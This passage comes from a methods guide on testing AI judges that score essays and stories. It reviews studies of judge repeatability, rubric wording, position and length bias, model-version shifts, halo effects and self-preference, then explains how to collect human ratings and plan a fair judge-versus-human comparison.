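The task and the scale are more likely explanations. A variance of 1,877 is a standard deviation of 43 points, or about one step on one criterion. That is small compared with the differences between the essays, which Sunkavalli chose to cover a wide range of scores. But if a judge's long-run averages for two essays were only 40 points apart and its errors were normally distributed, scoring each essay once would put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. An MT-Bench judge often compares two similar replies and has only three possible answers, so a small random error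 can change the verdict. An ENEM total also adds up five scores, whose errors partly cancel.

The length of the judge's reply may also affect how repeatable its scores are. The audit limited replies to 100 tokens, which left room for little more than the scores. The MT-Bench prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict, so random choices in the wording have more chances to change the outcome. Neither study separates the possible causes, so a repeatability figure should only be applied to similar texts, prompts and scales.

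### Rewording the rubric

A fair rewording keeps the criteria and the standard for each score. In the originality prompt, the anchor for 3 is "a familiar premise with at least one major unexpected turn". Changing it to "a well-known premise and one or more big surprises" is fair, but "a familiar premise with some surprises" makes a 3 easier to get because the surprises no longer have to be major.

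Sunkavalli tested a paraphrased rubric in each language and checked whether 11 judges stayed in the same order from harshest to most lenient. Kendall's tau between the orders under the original and paraphrased rubrics was 0.89 in Portuguese but 0.56 in English, well below the audit's threshold of 0.8. These values correspond to about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges changing order in Portuguese and about 12 in English.

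Part of the reason may be that most of the English judges gave similar average scores. On the first ASAP essay set, nine of the 11 averages were within seven percentage points of each other, so small shifts could easily reorder the judges. The gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was more stable, at 33% of the scale with the original wording and 26% with the paraphrase.

Restructuring a rubric is a bigger change than rewording it. When Sunkavalli replaced the five ENEM criteria with one overall score, some judges became harsher and others more lenient, with shifts ranging from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Results from an analytic rubric therefore may not carry over to a holistic one, even for the same judge and essays.

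### Swapping the order of texts

Swapping applies when the judge reads two or more texts together. The LongJudgeBench results showed that a judge may keep choosing the same position after the swap. Randomness can also cause this, so a researcher should count how often each position wins.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of stories in both orders, giving 200 verdicts with no ties. An unstable judge without a position preference would choose the story shown first about 100 times, because random errors favour each position equally. If the judge chooses the first story 130 times, position is almost certainly affecting its verdicts.

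The MT-Bench prompt that Haldar and Hockenmaier used tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the texts. These instructions may help, but a researcher still has to swap the texts to check whether their order affects the judgment.

### Changing the judge model

Different models can apply the same rubric with very different severity. On the ENEM essays, which are scored out of 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points. All the judges except Llama 3.3 were harsher than the reference.

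Correlation doesn't reveal any of this. All 12 judges correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would think the judges were nearly interchangeable. With a pass mark of 600, however, Amazon's Nova Lite would fail essays that the human reference passed, and these make up 56% of all the essays.

The ENEM scores are not an ideal reference because they come from websites that correct practice essays, and the data do not identify the raters. This makes each judge's absolute harshness uncertain but doesn't affect the gaps between judges. ASAP offers a better human comparison. Its two trained raters differed by at most 1% of the scale on average, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will tend to have a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges'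 was still 8 to 15 times larger.

A judge's severity can change from one set of texts to another. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge on ENEM but ranked in the middle on ASAP, where Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest. A researcher therefore has to measure severity on texts like the ones the judge will score.

Judges differ in more than severity. Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 score the same 200 samples for each quality. Alpha was between 0.42 and 0.68. The average Spearman correlations, which ignore severity, were almost the same (0.43 to 0.68), so the judges also disagreed about which texts were better. Scores for the same text varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge.

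Some of the disagreement between judges came from different readings of the criterion. For faithfulness, or whether an answer sticks to its source, GPT-4o mini required the source to state each causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. A more precise rubric could settle whether such inferences count, so large disagreements are a good place to look for gaps in the wording.

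For creative text, the best evidence on agreement between judges comes from *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026). A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote ten replies to each of 95 open-ended prompts. Five judges scored each reply for quality and novelty, and each set of ten for diversity, all from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Texts scored | Krippendorff's alpha | All five scores equal | All five within one point |
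|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 950 replies | 0.59 | 6.8% | 53.3% |
| Novelty | 950 replies | 0.65 | 8.0% | 62.9% |
| Diversity | 95 sets of ten | 0.39 | 5.3% | 38.9% |

Novelty had the highest agreement. Here it means how much a reply differs from the model's usual replies to the same prompt, so the judge has something specific to compare the reply with. Judging whether a story would surprise a well-read reader is harder, and agreement could be lower.

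The low figure for diversity is largely due to Gemini 3 Flash, which gave scores 0.62 to 1.16 points higher than the other judges and had a weighted kappa of only 0.24 to 0.30 with them. The other four judges had kappas of 0.45 to 0.61 with one another. But all four are OpenAI models, so they may agree because of similar training, and Gemini isn't necessarily the one that is wrong. The comparison included no human ratings and only one method of generating text, so it can't show which judge is most accurate.

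Pairs of judges rarely preferred opposite replies to the same prompt. This happened in 1.5% to 6.1% of novelty comparisons and 2.9% to 8.4% of quality comparisons. In most of the other disagreements, one judge gave the two replies the same score and the other scored them differently.

### Why more runs cannot remove a bias

Every judge in the ENEM audit scored every essay several times, so Sunkavalli could divide the variation in scores by source.

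| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Differences between essay topics | 836 | 3.5% |
| Judges' overall severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judges being harsher on particular topics | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judges being harsher on particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Differences between repeated runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |

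Averaging runs of the same judge shrinks only the last row. If a researcher picks one of these judges and averages k runs, the variance of its error relative to the average judge is

4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877 / k

The typical error is the square root of this, which is 98 points with one run and 92 with three. No number of runs can reduce it below 88, because averaging doesn't remove the judge's severity or its bias for or against particular essays, which are the same in every run.

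Running three different judges once each works better than running one judge three times. If the judges' errors are independent, averaging their scores divides every term by three and lowers the typical error to 57 points. But that error is measured from the average judge, and the 12 judges averaged 88 points below the human reference, a shared error that adding more judges can't correct.

Dependability is calculated without any of the three judge rows, so a judge can score highly on it and still be wrong. Sunkavalli compared the judges with people on the four ASAP essay sets, and even the best judge had a larger error than a second trained rater on three of them. The results therefore supported the pre-registered hypothesis about repeatability but not the one about accuracy.

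Severity accounts for only part of the error. Estimating each judge's average offset on 100 human-scored essays and subtracting it reduced the typical error against the ENEM reference from 191 to 160 points. Much of the remaining error comes from how the judges score individual essays, though the human scores also contain errors.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026), a smaller study, shows the same contrast between repeatability and accuracy. An instruction-tuned GPT-2 wrote 300 replies to 100 questions. Nine people scored each reply from 0 to 100, and two small models running locally scored it three times with an anchored rubric.

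| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Pearson correlation with people | Average over-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

LLaMA-3-8B's scores were more repeatable but less accurate. On the 60 replies to writing questions, the two judges' scores had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.13 with people's scores.

The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97, which is remarkably high for open-ended text. If the raters worked independently, disagreement among them can't explain the judges' poor results. The study's scope is narrow, though, because GPT-2 is a very weak writer by current standards and both judges are small and old. Tiwari also does not report the judges' temperature, and a temperature near 0 could explain much of their repeatability.

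### Changing the model version

Companies update and withdraw the models they host, sometimes without changing the name programs use to call them. The ENEM audit compared five pairs of older and newer models. In four pairs, the newer model was the next version in the same family. The fifth pair was Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

All five version changes affected severity by more than chance could explain. Average scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. They rose by 125 points from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite, and fell by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 and by 19 from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams could conclude that its students had become much worse at writing.

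Weighted kappa with the human scores also changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that new versions would change severity but leave agreement with people about the same. Someone tracking agreement would therefore often notice a new version, but they would need the average scores to tell whether the judge had become harsher or more lenient. The audit can't separate changes in the models from changes in the software that runs them, because all the judges ran on one hosting platform.

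Evaluators can test for these shifts by rescoring a fixed set of texts after every update, or on a schedule if updates can happen without notice. Comparing each text's old and new scores removes the effect of differences between texts, so the set can be small. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. The fifth, a 19-point shift, needed about 100 because the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of roughly 10 to 23 points.

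A fixed set can also reveal that a model is no longer available. During the audit, the provider retired Sonnet 4, and all 12 of Sunkavalli's test calls failed. The model had scored all the Portuguese essays but none of the English ones. Researchers who need the same judge for years are safer with a model whose weights they can store.

### Testing for a halo effect

An accurate judge's scores for different criteria should be correlated, because good writers are often good at several things. High correlations alone therefore aren't enough to show a halo effect.

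Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall level, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If essays that a judge scores higher than predicted on argument also tend to score higher than predicted on grammar, the residuals are correlated, which suggests that a general impression of the essay is affecting both scores.

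The planned comparison made the judges look worse than people. Their average residual correlation on ENEM was 0.26, compared with 0.15 for trained raters on ASAP. But the two figures came from different essays, languages and rubrics. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same ASAP criteria as the human raters, and the result reversed:

| ASAP essay set | Judges' median | The two human raters |
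|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' figures were between 0.00 and 0.26 in the first analysis. They rose in the second because the statistical model also included the AI judges' scores, so the measure depends heavily on which raters are included. Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, and regards the question as unresolved. These comparisons don't provide good evidence that AI judges have a stronger halo effect than trained people.

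A more practical test is to score the same texts with all the criteria in one call and then with one criterion per call. If the residual correlations fall with separate calls, the joint prompt was adding to the halo effect. For six of the cheaper judges, separate calls reduced the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Some of the effect remained, probably because the judge still reads the whole essay each time.

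### Testing for self-preference

A model may favour its own writing because the phrasing is familiar. Language models generate text to which they assign high probability, so a judge could rate its own habitual images as natural where a person would call them clichés. The same could happen with text from related models. Later sections cover evidence that judges favour AI-written stories and research paper sections over human-written ones.

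A judge may score its own stories highest because it is biased or because they are the best. Suppose judge A gives its own stories an average of 4.0 and judge B's stories 3.2, a gap of 0.8. Judge B gives A's stories 3.6 and its own 3.4, a gap of only 0.2. The 0.6 difference between these gaps suggests that at least one judge favours its own stories, and human ratings can show which. If people rate A's stories 0.4 higher than B's, judge A favours its own stories by 0.4 (0.8 − 0.4) and judge B favours its own by 0.2 (0.4 − 0.2).

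Dalerci and colleagues similarly compared the scores each of their three judges gave its own model's texts with its scores for other texts and with the other judges' scores for the same texts. They found no statistically significant self-preference after accounting for quality. For example, all three judges gave Mistral Large 3 the highest scores for factual correctness, so Mistral's high scores for its own texts were probably deserved. However, the test had only 40 texts from each judge's model per quality, so it could have missed a small bias.

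*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) checked for favouritism towards a model family. Participants worked with a GPT or Claude model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5, and human raters scored a sample without knowing which model had helped.

| Model family | GPT-5's average | Human average | Gap | Rank correlation with people |
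|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.85 | 3.52 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Claude | 3.56 | 3.40 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

GPT-5 gave both model families higher scores than people did, and the difference was 0.18 points larger for GPT. This is weak evidence of favouritism (p = 0.07). Bias probably doesn't explain the whole 0.29-point gap between the families in GPT-5's raw scores, because people also preferred the GPT results by 0.12 points.

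GPT-5's rankings also agreed more with people's on the Claude results. But the reported p-values imply only 27 cases per family, and two correlations from samples that small could easily differ this much by chance. The study therefore neither establishes nor rules out a modest family bias. It also used work that people produced with a model's help, which may carry less of the model's style than a story the model writes alone.

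### Testing for length and style preferences

Longer texts often contain more detail, so a preference for length can be reasonable up to a point. It becomes an error when the judge rewards length more than the criterion justifies. One check is the partial correlation, which estimates how closely the judge (J) and people (H) would agree if differences in length (L) played no part:

r(JH·L) = (r(JH) − r(JL) × r(HL)) / √((1 − r(JL)²) × (1 − r(HL)²))

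In Tiwari's study, LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.275 with people's scores and 0.091 with reply length, and people's scores had a correlation of 0.159 with length. Controlling for length lowers the correlation between judge and people only to 0.265, so length explains almost none of their agreement. For Qwen2.5-7B, controlling for length raises the correlation with people slightly, from 0.340 to 0.364. But the longest reply was only 365 characters, so these results can't show how either judge would treat a 2,000-word short story.

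Editing the texts is a stronger test because it changes length directly. A researcher can add sentences that repeat what a story has already said, then have the judge score both versions. A lower score may be fair, since padding makes stories duller, but a higher originality score would be hard to defend.

Testing whether style biases the scores requires different edits for consistency and creativity. Rewriting a conversation in more formal language should leave every contradiction in place, so a consistency judge's verdict should not change. A creativity judge, however, can be supposed to assess style. For example, fresh images count under the originality prompt, so adding ornate new ones might fairly raise the score. A safer edit for testing creativity scores is to make the sentences longer and more formal while keeping the plot, form and images the same.

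### Testing for scores bunched at the top

If a judge gives almost every story a 4 or 5, its scores can't separate good stories from excellent ones. The scores may also look very repeatable, because a judge that nearly always answers 4 will nearly always give a story the same score twice. The quickest check is to count how often the judge uses each score.

Bunched scores don't prove an error, since all the stories may be good. A researcher can check by adding texts with known flaws. They could add one clear contradiction to a conversation that had none to test consistency scores, or replace a story's unexpected turn with a stock one to test originality scores. If the scores barely change, the judge is missing differences that the rubric covers.

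Judges can also bunch scores towards the middle, scoring weak texts too high and strong ones too low. On ENEM, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points above the human reference, and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. This bunching might help explain why Tiwari's judges scored too high, if most of GPT-2's replies were poor.

But errors in the human scores can create the same pattern. Some essays are in the top fifth because a rater was too generous, and almost any second rater would score those lower. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the ASAP essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but they didn't on the third, and they exaggerated the differences on the fourth. Adding the same number of points to every score can't fix compression, because the weak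 essays need lower scores and the strong ones need higher scores.

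## Collecting human ratings to compare the judge with

To find out whether 2 is the right originality score for Mara's story, a researcher needs people to score the same stories, because none of these checks can show that. The result depends heavily on who those raters are and how they work.

### Whose ratings to collect

Almost any careful reader can check whether a conversation contradicts itself, unless it takes special knowledge to follow. With creative writing, different groups of readers can have opposite preferences. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 people from leading US graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compare pairs of literary excerpts. Each pair had one excerpt by a trained writer and one by a language model, both imitating the same famous author. The percentages below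 are for models that worked from a prompt, and are derived from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers | Chose the AI excerpt for quality | Chose the AI excerpt for style | Kappa within the group (quality, style) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 29% | 0.41, 0.58 |
| General readers | 57% | 51% | 0.08, 0.10 |

A judge that shared the trained writers' preferences on quality would agree poorly with the general readers' ratings. The general readers had low kappas because any two of them agreed on a particular pair little more often than chance would predict. But they weren't answering at random, since as a group they preferred the models' writing by far more than chance would explain.

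The groups sometimes prefer the same texts. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its excerpts for quality, at 58% and 70%. The trained readers came from the same pool as the people who wrote the human excerpts. Nobody judged their own work, but the readers and writers may share a taste for the kind of writing their programmes teach.

The best raters are usually the people whose reactions the judge's scores have to predict. A literary magazine that wants help sorting submissions needs ratings from editors, while a company that sells bedtime stories needs them from parents and children. Mixing groups without a plan makes the ratings hard to interpret. Tutone and colleagues collected 441 evaluations of 200 stories from 115 volunteers, who ranged from professors to people outside academia. Each story got about 2.2 evaluations on average, so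 its average rating depended partly on who read it.

### How many raters per text

Suppose each rating is the text's true score plus a random error, where the true score is the average that a very large panel of similar raters would give. One rater's reliability, r, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences in the texts' true scores. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n raters as R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

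Errors in the ratings limit how well any judge can match them. If the judge's own reliability is R_J and its scores would have a correlation of ρ with the true scores in the absence of random error, then

observed correlation = ρ × √(R_J × R)

A perfect judge has ρ = 1 and R_J = 1, so its correlation with the ratings can be at most √R, the human ceiling.

| Raters per text | Reliability if r = 0.30 | Ceiling | Reliability if r = 0.60 | Ceiling |
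|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2.2 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

If we assume that one rater's reliability in Tutone and colleagues' study was 0.30, even a perfect judge's scores could have a correlation of at most about 0.70 with the average ratings. An observed correlation of 0.35 would then be half the maximum. With ten raters per story, the maximum would be about 0.90.

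The ceiling is higher than the correlation between raters, so a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other and still be far from perfect. For example, two raters with a reliability of 0.30 have a correlation of 0.30, because both make errors, but a perfect judge would have a correlation of 0.55 with either of them. A judge with a correlation of 0.35 exceeds the correlation between the raters but reaches less than two-thirds of the ceiling.

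These formulas assume that raters make independent errors and that the value of r fits the design. If every rater scores every text, a harsh rater lowers all the averages equally and the correlation doesn't change. If different people score different texts, some texts get low averages because their raters were harsh, so r has to come from a version of the intraclass correlation that counts rater severity as error.

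A fixed budget is sometimes better spent on more texts than on more raters per text. Suppose a researcher can afford 400 ratings, r is 0.30, and the judge's correlation with the true scores is 0.60. After correcting for the ceiling, the estimate of that correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.10 with 200 texts and two raters each, compared with 0.13 with 40 texts and ten raters each. The 200-text design therefore estimates the judge's overall accuracy slightly better, but ten raters per text are more useful for finding which particular stories the judge got wrong.

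### Preparing the raters and hiding the authors

Before the main round, raters can independently score about ten practice texts and then discuss their differences. If one gives Mara's story a 2 and another a 4 because they disagree about what counts as a "major unexpected turn", the researcher can add an example to that anchor. The researcher should leave the practice texts out of the results.

Raters should work alone in the main round. The SummEval experts saw each other's scores, so a ceiling calculated from their agreement would probably be too high. Training can teach raters to repeat the researcher's own idea of creativity, which is why the consensual assessment technique leaves it out. A reasonable compromise is to train raters to use the scale and definition in the same way, without telling them which stories to rate highly.

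Raters shouldn't know who wrote a text or how the judge scored it, and each rater should get the texts in a different random order. For pairs, Chakrabarty and colleagues also randomised which excerpt appeared on the left. Raters can still respond to a text's style when the author's name is hidden. The trained readers were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt if an AI detector rated it as more likely to be machine-written. Features of the writing, especially the density of clichés, explained about 16% of this effect. The readers may have recognised AI writing and marked it down, or they may have disliked its style without guessing the source.

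Translation can also make human-written and AI-written stories seem more alike. In Tutone and colleagues' study, 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in Italian and English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, so anyone who read those in Italian was reading a model's wording.

### Matching the rubric and choosing the texts

Human raters and the judge need the same definitions and anchors. Tutone and colleagues gave both the same 11 definitions, but described the scores differently. For people, 1 meant "Poor" and 5 meant "Excellent", while the judge's prompt defined 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality. A story can show clear evidence of originality without being excellent, so this wording may have raised the judge's scores. The judge also scored each quality in a separate call, while people rated all of a story's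 qualities together, which probably made a halo effect more likely in the human ratings.

When human raters use the same rubric as the judge, comparing their scores shows whether the judge applies the rubric as people do, but not whether the rubric captures what readers mean by "creative". To test that, a researcher can ask a separate group to rate overall creativity without seeing the rubric, then compare those ratings with the rubric scores.

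The range of texts also affects the ceiling. Suppose the true scores and one rater's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so the rater's reliability is 0.50. If the researcher picks more similar stories and halves the standard deviation of the true scores, reliability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.20. The ceiling for one rater falls from 0.71 to 0.45, though neither the rater nor the judge has changed. Mixing prize-winning stories with incoherent ones raises the ceiling and makes almost any judge look good.

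The sample of texts for human raters should resemble the texts that the judge will score, with enough weak and strong ones to test both ends of the scale. A random sample may contain almost no contradictions. A researcher who plants some should report those results separately, because the planted cases make contradictions look more common than they are.

### Comparing texts written for the same prompt

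Raters also need to know what a text was responding to. In *Evaluating Text Creativity Across Diverse Domains* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three people rated the creativity of 400 pairs of short texts. Their intraclass correlation was 0.59 without a shared prompt and 0.75 when both texts answered the same prompt and the raters could see it.

It is hard to say whether one of the texts, "Your neighbor's alarm", is more creative than "Invest in the Future". But as an answer to "What else wakes you up besides an alarm?", it is clearly a joke, and more inventive than a reply that lists sunshine and birdsong. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from seeing the prompt. Replies to the same prompt may also have differed more obviously in creativity, which would make agreement easier.

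The researchers then built a dataset called CreataSet, mostly in Chinese. It starts with about 113,000 texts from eight sources, including jokes, lyrics, poems, prose and ordinary chatbot answers. Many of the literary texts had no prompt, so a model wrote one for each. Two other models, one much stronger than the other, answered every prompt twice, once normally and once with instructions to be creative. This added more than a million replies.

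People couldn't label that many pairs, so the training labels rely on two assumptions: the stronger model's reply is more creative than the weaker model's, and a reply written with the creative instructions is more creative than one written without them. When three people checked a sample, the first assumption was right 86.6% of the time and the second 81.4%.

For the test set, the researchers used human labels instead. Thirty people rated replies from 1 to 4, and their averages had a reliability of 0.92. If all 30 rated every reply, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that a single rater's reliability was about 0.28, close to the 0.30 in the earlier example. The researchers labelled a pair as different if the averages were more than 0.3 points apart and as a tie if they were less than 0.1 apart. They left pairs in between unlabelled, which removed some of the hardest decisions from the test.

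CrEval, the evaluator trained on this data, compares two replies to a prompt and picks the more creative one or labels them a tie. Its training data included each pair in both orders to reduce position bias.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Kappa | Same verdict after swapping the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrEval (14 billion parameters) | 76.2% | 0.61 | 94.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 0.61 | 89.2% |
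| o3 | 72.5% | 0.58 | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, the model CrEval started from | 66.1% | 0.52 | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 0.52 | 80.7% |

Training clearly improved the original model, but CrEval's kappa is almost the same as that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already an old model when the paper came out. CrEval also did less well on full stories. The researchers made 36 pairs from the TTCW stories and counted the human-written story in each pair as more creative. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of CrEval agreed with that label on 63.9% of the pairs, compared with 72.2% for o3 and 75.0% for DeepSeek-R1.

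CrEval's published mistakes suggest that it favors ornate language. For the question of why people always lose one sock, people preferred the reply "If both went missing, you wouldn't even notice," but CrEval chose one about solo dancers in a ballroom for socks. In another pair, people preferred three plain images, and CrEval chose a longer, more sentimental sentence. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they show the kind of error to look for.

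The researchers also used CrEval to choose examples for training a small model to write more creatively. People preferred the trained model's replies to GPT-4o-mini's in 58.8% of comparisons, while CrEval picked the trained model's replies in 68.8%. A judge that helped train a model may therefore overrate it, so the final comparison needs new human ratings.

### Criteria that shift as people read

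Even with a clear rubric, raters may change their minds about what it means. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), where nine industry practitioners built automatic checks for a language model that had to pull the names of people, companies and other entities out of 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria and marked outputs as good or bad, while a tool looked for checks that matched their marks.

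Five of the nine participants showed criteria drift, a term the paper introduced. They added criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes or reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. One of these two also marked some outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks. A different participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

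This was a small study of a fairly technical task, but the same thing could easily happen with stories. A rater may find a lighthouse keeper who can't swim surprising in the first story and predictable by the sixth. If all raters read the stories in the same order, the early ones get an unfair advantage.

Revising the rubric on a small set of texts first, ideally at least 20 varied ones, helps catch these shifts early. If a serious gap in the rubric appears during the main round, the researcher can revise it, but the raters then have to rescore the earlier texts. Otherwise, the dataset would mix scores from two different standards.

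*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) treats revision as a normal part of writing a rubric. The tool scores a draft rubric against a "rubric-of-rubrics" and suggests improvements, and users can keep editing the rubric as they apply it. In an experiment with 36 people, the tool led to better rubrics than the alternatives. However, an AI judge did most of the scoring, with validation by two human experts.

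People can also score the same idea differently at different times, even when the rubric stays the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea in each of two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. The human-written idea was the same both times, and its two ratings had an intraclass correlation of only 0.59. On the 0-to-10 scale, one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded measurement error.

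The paper describes this as drift, but it may be mostly inconsistency. The repeated idea's average rose by 0.44 points, but the confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero. The importance people gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria didn't change significantly either.

Repeating the idea was still useful. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues had adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first ratings and used it to pick new ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but when the researchers subtracted the change in the repeated idea's score, the difference was −0.16 and not statistically significant. A study of stories can run the same check by hiding a few repeated stories in each batch, preferably several per rater.

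### When to average the ratings

Averaging works well when raters share a standard and make independent mistakes, but it can still go wrong for contradictions. If only one of five raters notices that Mara never learned to swim, a majority vote will pass the story. Since the evidence is easy to quote, the researcher can show the two conflicting sentences to the other raters and ask again. The researcher should keep the original answers for calculating agreement.

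Averaging creativity ratings can hide real differences in taste. Suppose ten people rate the story told through shuffled fuel records, and five give it a 5 while five give it a 1. Its average is 3, the same as for a story that all ten found ordinary and gave a 3. A judge that gives both stories a 3 matches the averages perfectly but misses that half the readers loved the first one.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such differences in five collections with 1,471 texts and 101 raters. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotion. They trained a model for each rater to predict which of two texts that person would prefer, then grouped the raters by which features mattered most. One group, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts,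 focused more on how themes and emotions developed.

This may explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI writing and others find the opposite. But each collection used mainly one kind of rater, so the groups may partly reflect differences in the texts and rating scales. The 17 features also leave out much of what readers respond to, such as references to other books.

Keeping every individual rating lets a researcher check whether the raters have distinct tastes. If they split into the same two groups over several experimental stories, it makes sense to average each group separately and compare the judge with both. If the disagreements follow no pattern, one average is probably fine. A later section covers judges fitted to individual raters.

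### More than one reasonable answer

A single rater sometimes finds two answers acceptable. Mara "had never learned to swim", but she may have learned during the winter, so a rater might accept either a pass or a fail for consistency and choose one only because the form requires it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and shows that ordinary ratings can hide it.

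Consider two stories that each get 60% fails and 40% passes.

| What raters think | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "fail" is reasonable | 60% | 20% |
| Only "pass" is reasonable | 40% | 0% |
| Both are reasonable | 0% | 80% |

If the undecided raters of story B split evenly between pass and fail, stories A and B get the same recorded answers, even though 80% of raters would accept a pass for B and only 40% would for A. No analysis of the recorded answers can recover this difference.

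Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, and call the marked answers a response set. For each text, the researcher calculates the share of raters and the share of repeated judge runs that accept each answer, then averages the squared differences between the two shares. This measure penalizes a judge only slightly for giving a borderline story a different but acceptable verdict.

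The researchers tested the effect on 11 rating tasks with eight judge models. In a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when judged against ordinary ratings. With response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude was 30% worse at matching people's decisions about which comments to block. The existing human ratings didn't include response sets, so the researchers had to simulate them by assuming how often people who chose one answer would also have accepted another. The size of the effect depends on those assumptions.

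Their recommendations depend on what a researcher can still change:

- Before collecting ratings, add a clearly defined "maybe" option, or tell raters how to resolve borderline cases.
- If the rubric can't settle those cases, collect response sets.
- If ordinary ratings already exist, collect both kinds for a small sample. In the experiments, 100 texts were enough to get most of the benefit.
- If only ordinary ratings are available, compare the full spread of people's answers with the judge's, instead of reducing each text to a majority vote.

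Response sets take raters more effort, and the method doesn't cover continuous scales. It works for ordered scores, so someone rating Mara's story for originality could mark both 2 and 3. For consistency, a "maybe" option is probably simpler. The rater would choose it when the story never resolves an apparent contradiction but a plausible explanation exists.

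## Testing whether the judge can stand in for human raters

A researcher who has human ratings can test whether the judge could do a rater's job. The result is much more convincing if the researcher makes most of the decisions before seeing how well the judge does.

### Planning the comparison

Researchers should test the judge on texts that played no part in building it. This excludes texts used to revise the rubric or to choose between models or settings, as when Kamoi and colleagues chose o4-mini and Li and colleagues chose a cutoff. A simple safeguard is to split the human-rated texts at random. The researcher uses one part to write the rubric, pick examples for the prompt and choose the model, and uses the other part only once, at the end, to test the judge.

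The researcher should decide in advance which measure to use and what value is good enough. Otherwise they may be tempted to report whichever of kappa, Spearman's correlation and percentage agreement is highest. They should also report each criterion separately, because a judge can agree well with human raters on one and poorly on another.

A fair comparison measures the judge and the raters against the same standard. The judge has an unfair advantage if the researcher compares it with the raters' average but compares each rater only with other individual raters. A better method leaves out each rater in turn and compares both the judge and that rater with the average of the others.

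Every figure needs a confidence interval. If a judge agrees with people on 80 of 100 stories, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%. If it agrees on 24 of 30, the rate is still 80%, but the interval runs from about 63% to 90%. The researcher can use a bootstrap to find the interval for the gap between judge–human and human–human agreement. This means drawing a new sample of the same size from the test texts, allowing repeats, and recalculating both figures. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps gives the interval.

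If the plan allows the judge's correlation to fall 0.10 short of a rater's, the whole interval for the difference (judge minus rater) has to lie above −0.10. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to show that the judge is as good as a rater, since a small test will often give that result for a poor judge too.

### Ranking models and scoring single texts

The plan also has to specify whether the judge will score individual texts or only rank the models that wrote them. For example, if three models write four stories each, the judge could score all twelve stories or only rank the three models.

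| Model | Human scores | Human average | Judge's scores for the same stories | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
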